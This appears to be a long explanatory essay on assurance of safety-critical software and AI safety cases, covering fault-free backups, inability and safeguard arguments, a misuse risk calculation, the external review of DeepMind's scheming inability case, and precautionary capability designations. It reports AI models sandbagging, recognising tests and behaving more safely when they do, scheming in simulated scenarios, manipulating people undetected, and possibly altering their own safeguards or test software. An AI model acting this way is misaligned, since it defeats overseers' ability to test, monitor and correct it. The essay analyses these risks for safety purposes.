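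Programmers who work separately still make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that a second version brings some gain in reliability.

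Two AI filters that learned from the same examples will probably struggle with the same requests. A filter and a person may have fewer weaknesses in common, but a company shouldn't assume so when it can measure the overlap. If it runs both safeguards on the same 400 dangerous requests, both should miss about one of them if their misses are independent, and about ten if the same 10% of requests are hardest for both.

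Joint failures are much harder to measure when failures are rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions of a program vote on each answer. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. If the testers then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

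The benefits agency can still multiply its tool's 1.6% by its caseworkers' 5% if it measured the 5% in a trial on the tool's own wrong flags, because that trial already accounts for cases that are hard for both the tool and the caseworkers.

### A complex system with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby identified a case in which multiplying probabilities is safe. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. Its target is at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its design might be free of faults.

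A fault-free backup never fails. The pair can therefore fail only if the main system fails on this occasion and the backup's design contains a fault. Whether it does is the same on every occasion, so one failure of the main system doesn't make it any more likely. This is the difference from two ordinary safeguards, where a failure of the first suggests that the case is a hard one and that the second will fail too. The chance that the pair fails is therefore at most:

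probability that the main system fails × probability that the backup has a fault

If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup has a fault, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Testing the pair directly to that level would take about 460,000 failure-free trials, compared with about 4,600 to test the main system to 1 in 1,000.

The result depends on these assumptions:

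- Either system can make the plant safe by itself, and the two share almost no equipment.
- "Fault-free" means that the backup never fails in the way that matters, however long it runs.
- The figure for the main system comes from tests that match real use and have a reliable oracle.

Littlewood and Rushby also assume that a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so the true failure rate may be much lower than the formula gives.

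In practice, assessors don't know either number exactly, and one mistake, such as an error in the plant's safety requirements, could undermine both. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a separate probability that both systems fail for a common reason. They suggest 1 in 100,000, which raises the total to about 2 in 100,000. Improving the two systems further then achieves little. If engineers reduced both numbers to 1 in 10,000, the product would be a thousand times smaller, but the total would only halve.

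Another rule, from Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the main system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the chance of a fault in the backup is below 1 in 10,000. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. The rule holds even if the two doubts have the same cause.

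### Where the 1 in 100 comes from

The probability that the backup has a fault depends heavily on process evidence, meaning evidence about how it was developed and checked, because tests alone can't show that a design is fault-free. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development and checking methods might have produced for this task. The 1 in 100 figure is the share of those programs that would contain a fault, so it depends largely on those methods. Mathematical proof and analysis of the finished design can reduce it further.

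This partly answers the critics of process standards, who see no good reason why prescribed techniques should produce a particular failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby connect careful work to the chance of having no faults at all, which seems to me more believable. They report that aircraft guidelines already allow a related trade, in which developers do less work on a complicated main system in return for doing more on a simple monitor. For a function that needs Level A assurance, the highest level, developers can combine a main system built to the less demanding Level C with a Level A monitor.

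The number is still a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of estimating it, and they chose 1 in 100 because they considered it very conservative. A developer's past successes are weak evidence for it. Littlewood and Strigini's article gives a formula by which somebody who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed in all of n projects should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row, all on projects similar to the new one. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops ways to use the operating record of earlier, similar systems.

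### Which AI safeguards are simple enough

Most AI safeguards don't qualify. Developers expect a classifier to miss something, so the probability that it is imperfect is practically 1. The formula then gives it no credit, however useful it is. The same is true of a human reviewer or a monitor that reads an AI agent's reasoning. A company that relies on any of these safeguards has to measure how often the safeguard and the main system fail together.

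The best candidates are small pieces of ordinary software or hardware that enforce a narrow rule, such as a spending limit, a short list of commands that an agent may run or a computer with no network connection. The benefits agency could program its payment database to stop a payment only after a caseworker has recorded a confirmation. Its engineers could check this rule very thoroughly, but it would guarantee only that a caseworker had confirmed the flag, and the caseworker could still be wrong.

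A monitor can follow its rule correctly and still cause harm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as impossible. When the aircraft did roll that fast, the monitor flagged a failed data connection and reset it. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor worked as its designers intended. Similarly, a spending limit could stop an AI agent from making a legitimate emergency payment.

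Unlike a reactor, an AI agent may be able to alter its own safeguards, for example by editing its list of permitted commands. The failure that makes the agent dangerous may then also disable the backup. The multiplication is valid only if the agent can't alter the safeguard or reach the same result by another route.

### Several lines of evidence for one claim

A safety case can use a multi-legged argument, which supports one claim with two or more lines of evidence, or legs, in the hope that a flaw in one won't affect the others. For example, a British defence standard suggested basing one leg on mathematical proof and another on statistical testing. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) examines how such diversity affects confidence.

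*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses a simplified argument that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first leg of the argument is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, and the second is a check that the software matches its specification. The first leg would be undermined by a faulty oracle, which is the means of judging whether a test result is correct, and the second by a wrong specification. The two problems may be related, since testers who have misunderstood what the system should do may also misjudge the test results.

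Under one set of assumptions, each leg of the argument alone leaves a 12% chance that the claim is false, and both together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two 12% figures, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%. In another version, a wrong specification makes a faulty oracle much more likely. Testing alone then leaves a 7.4% chance that the claim is false, and adding the second leg reduces it only to 6.2%. An AI company that uses the same model to grade its evaluations and its filter tests has a similar weakness, because one bad grader could make both sets of results look good.

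### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can make a claim less believable. In one example, an expert is 99.6% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The system then passes 17,921 tests without failure, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%.

The expert expected the software to fail about four times in 10,000 demands, or about seven times in the tests. No failures appeared, so the software may be better than expected, or the oracle may be missing failures. The probability of a faulty oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believes that a faulty oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and that software built to a wrong specification would fail about a third of the time. The perfect result therefore makes a disaster seem much more likely than before.

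They found these numbers by searching for an extreme case, and they don't say whether real experts hold such beliefs. Their model also assumes that a faulty oracle never reports a failure. Still, the reasoning is sound. Suppose managers hide 200 wrong flags in the work of caseworkers who usually confirm 5% of wrong flags, and the caseworkers reject all 200. At their usual error rate, the chance of this is less than 1 in 20,000, so the managers should suspect that the caseworkers recognised the planted files.

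Testers can guard against this by giving the oracle some results they know are wrong and checking that it rejects them. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method for estimating the probability that a safety case's conclusion is true, based on how the case divides its claims into smaller ones. Such methods are unlikely to help if the assessors overlook a flaw that several lines of evidence share.

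### When users adapt or the model changes

A failure rate describes a safeguard in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to convert test results from one setting to another.

Attackers deliberately change the mix of requests. The chatbot company's two safeguards each miss half of the hardest 10% of dangerous requests, and with the original mix, 2.5% of dangerous requests get past both. An attacker who discovers which requests are hard will send only those, and 25% will get through. If each attempt has the same independent chance, ten attempts give the attacker a 94% chance of at least one success. The 2.5% figure no longer describes the risk, even though neither safeguard has become worse.

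A simple backup has another advantage. If a spending limit has no faults, it works on every request, so attackers gain nothing by changing the mix of requests. They can still look for harmful actions that the limit doesn't cover, such as making many small payments.

Updates cause a different problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. They think the only way to become confident in the repaired version is to run it for a long time without a failure. A company that claimed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for its old model would need another 46,000 successful trials to make the same claim for the new one from testing alone. At five minutes each, grading the results would take one person about two years of work for every update.

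The company can reuse some of the old evidence if the change is small, but Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The company can also keep its simplest safeguards separate from the model, so that updating the model doesn't change them. Its engineers then don't have to prove the spending limit correct again, although they should still check whether the new model can get around it.

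## Safety cases for AI: arguments from inability and arguments from safeguards

A company that wants to release a powerful AI system can argue that the system is too weak to cause a disaster, or that safeguards would stop it from causing one. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). For AI, control means that safeguards would prevent a disaster, trustworthiness means that a system capable of great harm reliably behaves as intended, and deference means relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

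### How an inability argument works

An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the disaster in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. It has six steps:

1. A red team, a group of people who play the part of attackers, lists ways in which users or the system itself could cause the disaster.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any system able to carry out those plans could also do.
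3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after developers train it on examples of people doing them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. The system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding plans, compared with the users and the system.

The proxy task has to be easier than the real one. If any system that can break into a company's network can also spot a badly protected login page, a system that can't spot the page can't break in. But if the proxy is harder than the break-in, a system could fail the proxy and still be able to break in.

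The third and fourth steps deal with hidden abilities. Developers can prove a system has an ability by getting it to perform the task once, but a failure may only mean they asked badly. A more advanced system might also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers don't yet understand when training on examples fails to reveal an ability.

Users may also improve a system after release by building better software around it. Developers therefore want a margin of safety, which they can demonstrate by showing that the system also fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task.

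Clymer and colleagues think an argument from inability can be very strong for a weak model. But they expect it to stop working as AI improves, because a system that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

### What changes when the system is capable

A safeguard argument relies on restrictions on the system, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. The developer has to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) secure, because anyone with a copy could run the model without the safeguards. The developer also has to show that neither users nor the system can get around the restrictions and cause the disaster. This means repeating the six steps with the safeguards switched on, assuming that some users and some copies of the system will try the best plan available to them.

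A safeguard argument is therefore an inability argument about a larger system, and it requires more testing. A company relying on inability can stop testing once its model has convincingly failed the proxy tasks. If the model passes, the company has to use the results to work out how much harm the model could do and what the safeguards must prevent. It also has to test separately how hard those safeguards are to defeat.

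AISI points out that a company relying on safeguards against misuse must still argue from inability that its system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also moves from inability to safeguards once a model has dangerous capabilities. Companies can combine types of argument, as Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* does with claims about its models' abilities, goals and monitoring.

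Safeguard arguments also stop working once AI systems are capable enough. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that they depend on a red team at least as capable as the attacker. Well-paid experts can probably outdo an amateur criminal. But if the attacker is an AI system that manipulates people as well as human experts do, the red team's failure to get past the safeguards is only weak evidence that the system would fail too. The developer would then have to argue that the system is trustworthy.

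### Measuring how much effort safeguards add

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out a detailed safeguard argument with AISI staff in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their imaginary developer can't argue from inability because it has found that its AI assistant could help a novice (someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, uses classifiers to block those that get through, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report weaknesses and updates its models daily to fix them.

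The developer first measures how much effort it takes to defeat these safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm, and a red team tries to get useful answers. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). For each member of the team, the grades produce a curve relating time spent to requests fulfilled.

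The developer lets red-team members keep their accounts because bans would keep interrupting the test. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores, based on a separate test of how long people take to get around the identity checks. Red-team members earn large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have little reason to go easy on the safeguards.

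### From effort to risk

The developer then estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what novices would cause without it. In any scenario, the expected harm in a year is:

attempts per year × harm per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success for a novice who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the expected harm with no assistant.

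Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to get past the safeguards for r requests. Then:

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some novices will have given up by then.

Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, giving up after one month in 80 of them and after six months in the other 20. If the safeguards double the time needed, a novice achieves in six months with the safeguarded assistant what would take three months without safeguards.

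| | Chance of success after one month | Chance after six months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.20 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.5% | 5% | 1.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.48 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.28 successes a year, compared with 1.2 for the unguarded one. If each success does $100 million of damage, the assistant adds $28 million of expected harm a year with safeguards and $120 million without them. A developer that limits added expected harm to $50 million a year could release the safeguarded version. But if the experts should have estimated 200 attempts instead of 100, the added harm is $56 million and the safety case fails, even though the safeguards are just as effective.

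### After the release

Many more people will look for weaknesses once the assistant is public. The developer therefore keeps its red team working and reruns the calculation as new weaknesses appear. It also promises that if the estimate is heading above the limit, it will improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated a sudden and total failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices need a long time to complete an attempt, so the developer would have two months to spare. The argument doesn't work for harms that somebody could cause in a few days, and the researchers leave that problem open.

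Almost every input to this safety case comes from an inquiry:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which routes to harm the assistant opens up | Capability evaluations, interpreted by experts |
| A representative set of harmful requests | Experts' study of those routes |
| Attempts per year, time novices will spend, harm per success | Survey of experts |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Survey of experts |
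| Chance of success with the unguarded assistant | Capability evaluations and experts |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Capability evaluations and experts |
| Time needed to defeat the safeguards | Red-team test and grading of answers |
| Time lost to a ban | Separate red-team test, plus expert judgement |
| Whether the tested safeguards match the deployed ones | Comparison of the two, judged by experts |
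| Whether the assistant behaves in use as it did in tests | Research on deceptive models, plus expert judgement |
| Whether the safeguards are getting weaker | Continued red-teaming and outside reports |
| Time before a total failure pushes risk over the limit | Simulation based on the inputs above |

The developer chooses the limit and the one-month deadline, but the deadline must also pass the simulation. A developer that skipped capability evaluations because it trusted its classifiers would have no figures for the assistant without safeguards, so it couldn't calculate how much they reduce the risk.

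The calculation is only as reliable as these inputs. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that a newly discovered weakness doesn't change how many people try, which seems optimistic if news of it spreads widely. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible approach for developers to adapt.

The evidence that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use may also go out of date, because it relies partly on a judgement that language models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* has since found that Google's Gemini models sometimes recognise a test and typically behave more safely when they do. The example's second defence is that a model with bad goals of its own would probably have no interest in helping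 novices. That still seems reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't address danger from the model itself.

### DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published an inability case about that danger in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025). It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues).

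As the reviewers describe it, DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its deployment and can use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The evidence is its results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

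The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities. But if the first premise is true, showing that it lacked either one would be enough, so the dispute is about whether that premise is true.

DeepMind supported that premise by comparing an AI system to its employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. Some of the reviewers wondered whether this was an inability argument, since it relies on human oversight. Their doubt was reasonable, because the stealth a model needs depends on how closely people are watching. If staff stop checking the model's work carefully, a less stealthy model becomes dangerous, even though its test scores haven't changed.

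The reviewers, who included Robin Bloomfield, used Assurance 2.0, which he developed with Rushby. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and for listing many of its weaknesses. They then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. They did not use these to argue that Gemini will cause harm.

### Counter-case 1: the evaluations

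The first counter-case is that the test results can't support such a strong claim. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests measured much the same thing, which was whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

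Suppose a model has situational awareness but fails any given test half the time. If the eleven tests were independent, it would fail all of them once in 2,048 attempts. If nine of them always gave the same result, it would fail all eleven once in eight attempts.

The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the latter, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had taken no measures against sandbagging. A model that understood its situation might deliberately fail the tests for situational awareness, so relying on the result partly assumes the inability it is meant to prove.

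Overlapping tests and missing checks for sandbagging are serious faults, but DeepMind could at least partly fix both with more varied tests and training designed to bring out hidden abilities. The reviewers' broader complaint, that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, far below what testing can show, is harder to act on. It is a good reason for DeepMind to claim less, but it applies equally to any AI safety case based on tests. The reviewers' more measured verdict is easier to accept. They concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini lacked the specific behaviours tested, and only weakly support the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in use.

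### Counter-case 2: human oversight

The second counter-case is that DeepMind assumed its oversight worked. The company did not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down. An AI system can also act faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can read. If it helps write the monitors that will watch its successors, the oversight may become unreliable.

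The reviewers cited two accidents to show that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which for financial damage was $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of that, whereas CrowdStrike's update may have cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone. DeepMind's headline claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, so these accidents are relevant even if its argument was about scheming. They also show that one bad change can do its damage before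 anyone reacts, so a scheming model might need to stay hidden only until its change goes live.

This is probably the most damaging of the three counter-cases. Better tests of Gemini could address much of the first, but they would not measure how well DeepMind's staff catch sabotage. The company would have to test its reviewers, for instance by planting harmful changes in their ordinary work.

### Counter-case 3: product evidence alone

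The third counter-case is that DeepMind relied on product evidence, the test results, without process evidence about how the company works. The reviewers identified four gaps:

- Developers keep updating models, and results for one version may not apply to the next.
- Nobody had independently checked the test software, which a model working inside the company might be able to alter.
- DeepMind described no one with the authority to resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight.
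- It gave no evidence about its safety culture or the competence of the people running the tests.

The first two gaps directly affect whether the results can be trusted. The benefits agency has the first problem whenever it updates its tool. DeepMind said its case should hold for Gemini's immediate successors for about four months, but it set no measurable conditions for when the case would expire. This is a weakness because the company is working to improve planning and other skills that also help a model scheme.

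The other two gaps are harder to judge from outside, because DeepMind may well have had suitable managers and procedures that it did not describe in a research paper. Even excellent managers and procedures wouldn't show that Gemini lacks stealth capabilities, but they would give reason to believe that somebody will notice when it acquires them.

### What the case was for

The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The company's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 called its approach to misalignment exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. If the case was only research, many of the criticisms are about what it would need before anyone relied on it, and it is unclear what argument about scheming, if any,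 supported the model's deployment.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it doesn't appear to have published a reply. On 17 April 2026, ten days before the review's date, Google DeepMind added new "tracked capability levels" to its framework, including one for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels cover significant but not severe harm, so the company now watches for the two abilities at a lower level of danger.

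The reviewers also noted that DeepMind had tested whether Gemini could scheme but not whether it tended to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* examines that tendency and reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a more adversarial version of the automated auditor. A low rate can't support an inability argument, because a model that occasionally misbehaves is able to misbehave. It could support a trustworthiness argument if the models behave the same way when they don't suspect a test.

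### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their long history in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. But that history gives little reason to expect the same benefits if AI researchers leave out the methods those industries use.

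They think the biggest omission from AI safety cases is how the system was developed. These cases mostly concern whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas safety engineers collect evidence from the start of a system's design until its retirement. An aircraft is safe because of many careful design decisions, and test flights are only part of the evidence. This is compatible with Habli's earlier criticism of process standards, because he wants process evidence to support test results, not replace them.

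The criticism only partly applies to the misuse example, in which the developer keeps testing its safeguards after release. But that example begins with a finished assistant and doesn't consider whether the developer could have made it less dangerous during training.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues that regulators should read a "risk case" by outside experts alongside each developer's safety case. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This objection is weaker, because the review of DeepMind's case came close to being a risk case and found problems that the company had not listed.

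Their own case study covers two hazardous events, a model deceiving its developers about its goals and a model helping somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For each, they ask for evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. They follow the usual order in safety engineering, which is to remove a hazard if possible, reduce its likelihood or severity if not, and have a named risk owner decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For weapons, a developer that couldn't remove all the dangerous information from its training data would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further guardrails and record the remaining risk.

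The case study is a template for a safety case. It draws on published research on various systems and doesn't estimate how much risk would remain for any particular model. Still, it includes options that the misuse example leaves out. For example, the developer in the invented calculation might filter its training data well enough to cut the expected harm added by the unguarded assistant from $120 million to $40 million a year. The assistant would then stay under the $50 million limit even if every safeguard failed, so the developer could argue from inability again.

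## Safeguards adopted because tests could not rule out danger

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that they could not show were too weak to cause a disaster. They applied the safeguards they had planned for dangerous models, although they had not established that these models were dangerous.

Both companies' policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect that May, the company could keep its ordinary protections only if it could show that a model was far enough below each threshold. This meant listing the likely routes to harm, testing for the skills they require, trying hard to draw out those skills from a version without safety training, and forecasting how much the results might soon improve. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to "act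 as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

### Claude Opus 4

One of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that crossed it required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold to need only the baseline protections, ASL-2. It then decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

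That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company was still evaluating the model and "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Testing takes longer to reach a conclusion as models approach a threshold. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections, because it expected to get some of them wrong at first.

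The protections included classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, slower monitors that review conversations afterwards, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, one of which restricts how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

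*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, is a personal account by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. He reports that after nine more months and a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high but couldn't make a good enough case that it was low. He calls this a "grey zone" and expects to be in it for a long time.

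### OpenAI's "High" designations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. It requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High, and during development if the model reaches Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, as High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model past it.

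The test results were mixed. A version of the agent without refusal training scored below the median expert's 42% on a test of correcting published laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with the agent. Their findings suggest that it could cut days of research to minutes, but its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

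OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary designation the following month. In cybersecurity, its models' scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November. In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'". OpenAI still judged each model individually, and it found that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model released that month, did not reach High in cybersecurity.

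In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model was capable enough to reach that level. By May, OpenAI was also treating GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both cybersecurity and biology, a first for its Instant models.

People can easily mistake such a precaution for a finding. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", whereas the company's blog post about the release said OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. The designation is better read as a sign of OpenAI's uncertainty than as a measurement of how well the model can hack.

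### The argument for acting early

The companies' reasoning has three premises:

1. Tests give no clear verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold.
2. Adequate safeguards exist, and the company can afford them.
3. Adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary costs less than leaving out ones that turn out to be needed.

Therefore the company should act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

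How far the third premise supports this conclusion depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. In the invented misuse calculation in the previous section, safeguards reduced the expected harm that an AI assistant adds from $120 million a year to $28 million, so they prevented $92 million. Suppose they cost $10 million a year in computing power and lost customers, and the company doesn't know whether the assistant is dangerous at all. It should add them if:

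probability that the assistant is dangerous × $92 million > $10 million

This is true for any probability above about 11%, so the company should act well before it thinks danger is more likely than not.

On the same figures, if the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is dangerous, a perfect test would let it drop the safeguards half the time and save an average of $5 million a year. At 90%, the test would save an average of only $1 million a year. A company that already strongly suspects danger can therefore reasonably add the safeguards and skip an expensive test meant only to confirm the suspicion.

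The company still has to run the capability evaluations and red-team tests that the $92 million figure is based on. It also pays the $10 million, while other people would suffer most of the harm. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore wait until it was much surer of the danger before adding safeguards. A published rule such as Anthropic's helps correct this, because managers then have to justify leaving the safeguards out.

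### Replacing a verdict or replacing an inquiry

Tests can fail to establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A company that then treats the model as dangerous is using that assumption in place of a conclusion. The assumption replaces testing only if the company also stops testing, or never starts, because the safeguards are in place.

Anthropic treated Opus 4 as though it had crossed one capability threshold, without determining whether it had. Its policy still required it to check that the model was far enough below the next threshold, which in weapons development was the ability to substantially help a state programme that already had expert teams. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next set of protections. The release therefore relied on safeguards for the first threshold and on the model falling short of the second.

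OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent. It tested the agent's biological abilities before release, and outside experts examined whether the agent could help design new biological weapons, a more serious danger. They rated none of its attempts as Critical. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends both the precautionary designation and the outside testing to other developers. The praise is fair because OpenAI did both, whereas South Wales Police had only their officers' checks.

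### How Astra got a verdict

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. A model is at that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI kept testing Astra and paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules.

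Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The score was weak evidence, because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials run by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

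OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, at first limiting access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It warned other users that the new monitoring might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI resolved its doubt in less than four weeks, whereas Anthropic still had no clear answer about Opus 4 after nine months. The difference is probably due to what testers can observe. They can safely try a browser attack on their own computers and see whether it works. But they can't let a novice build a real biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they have to rely on proxy tasks.

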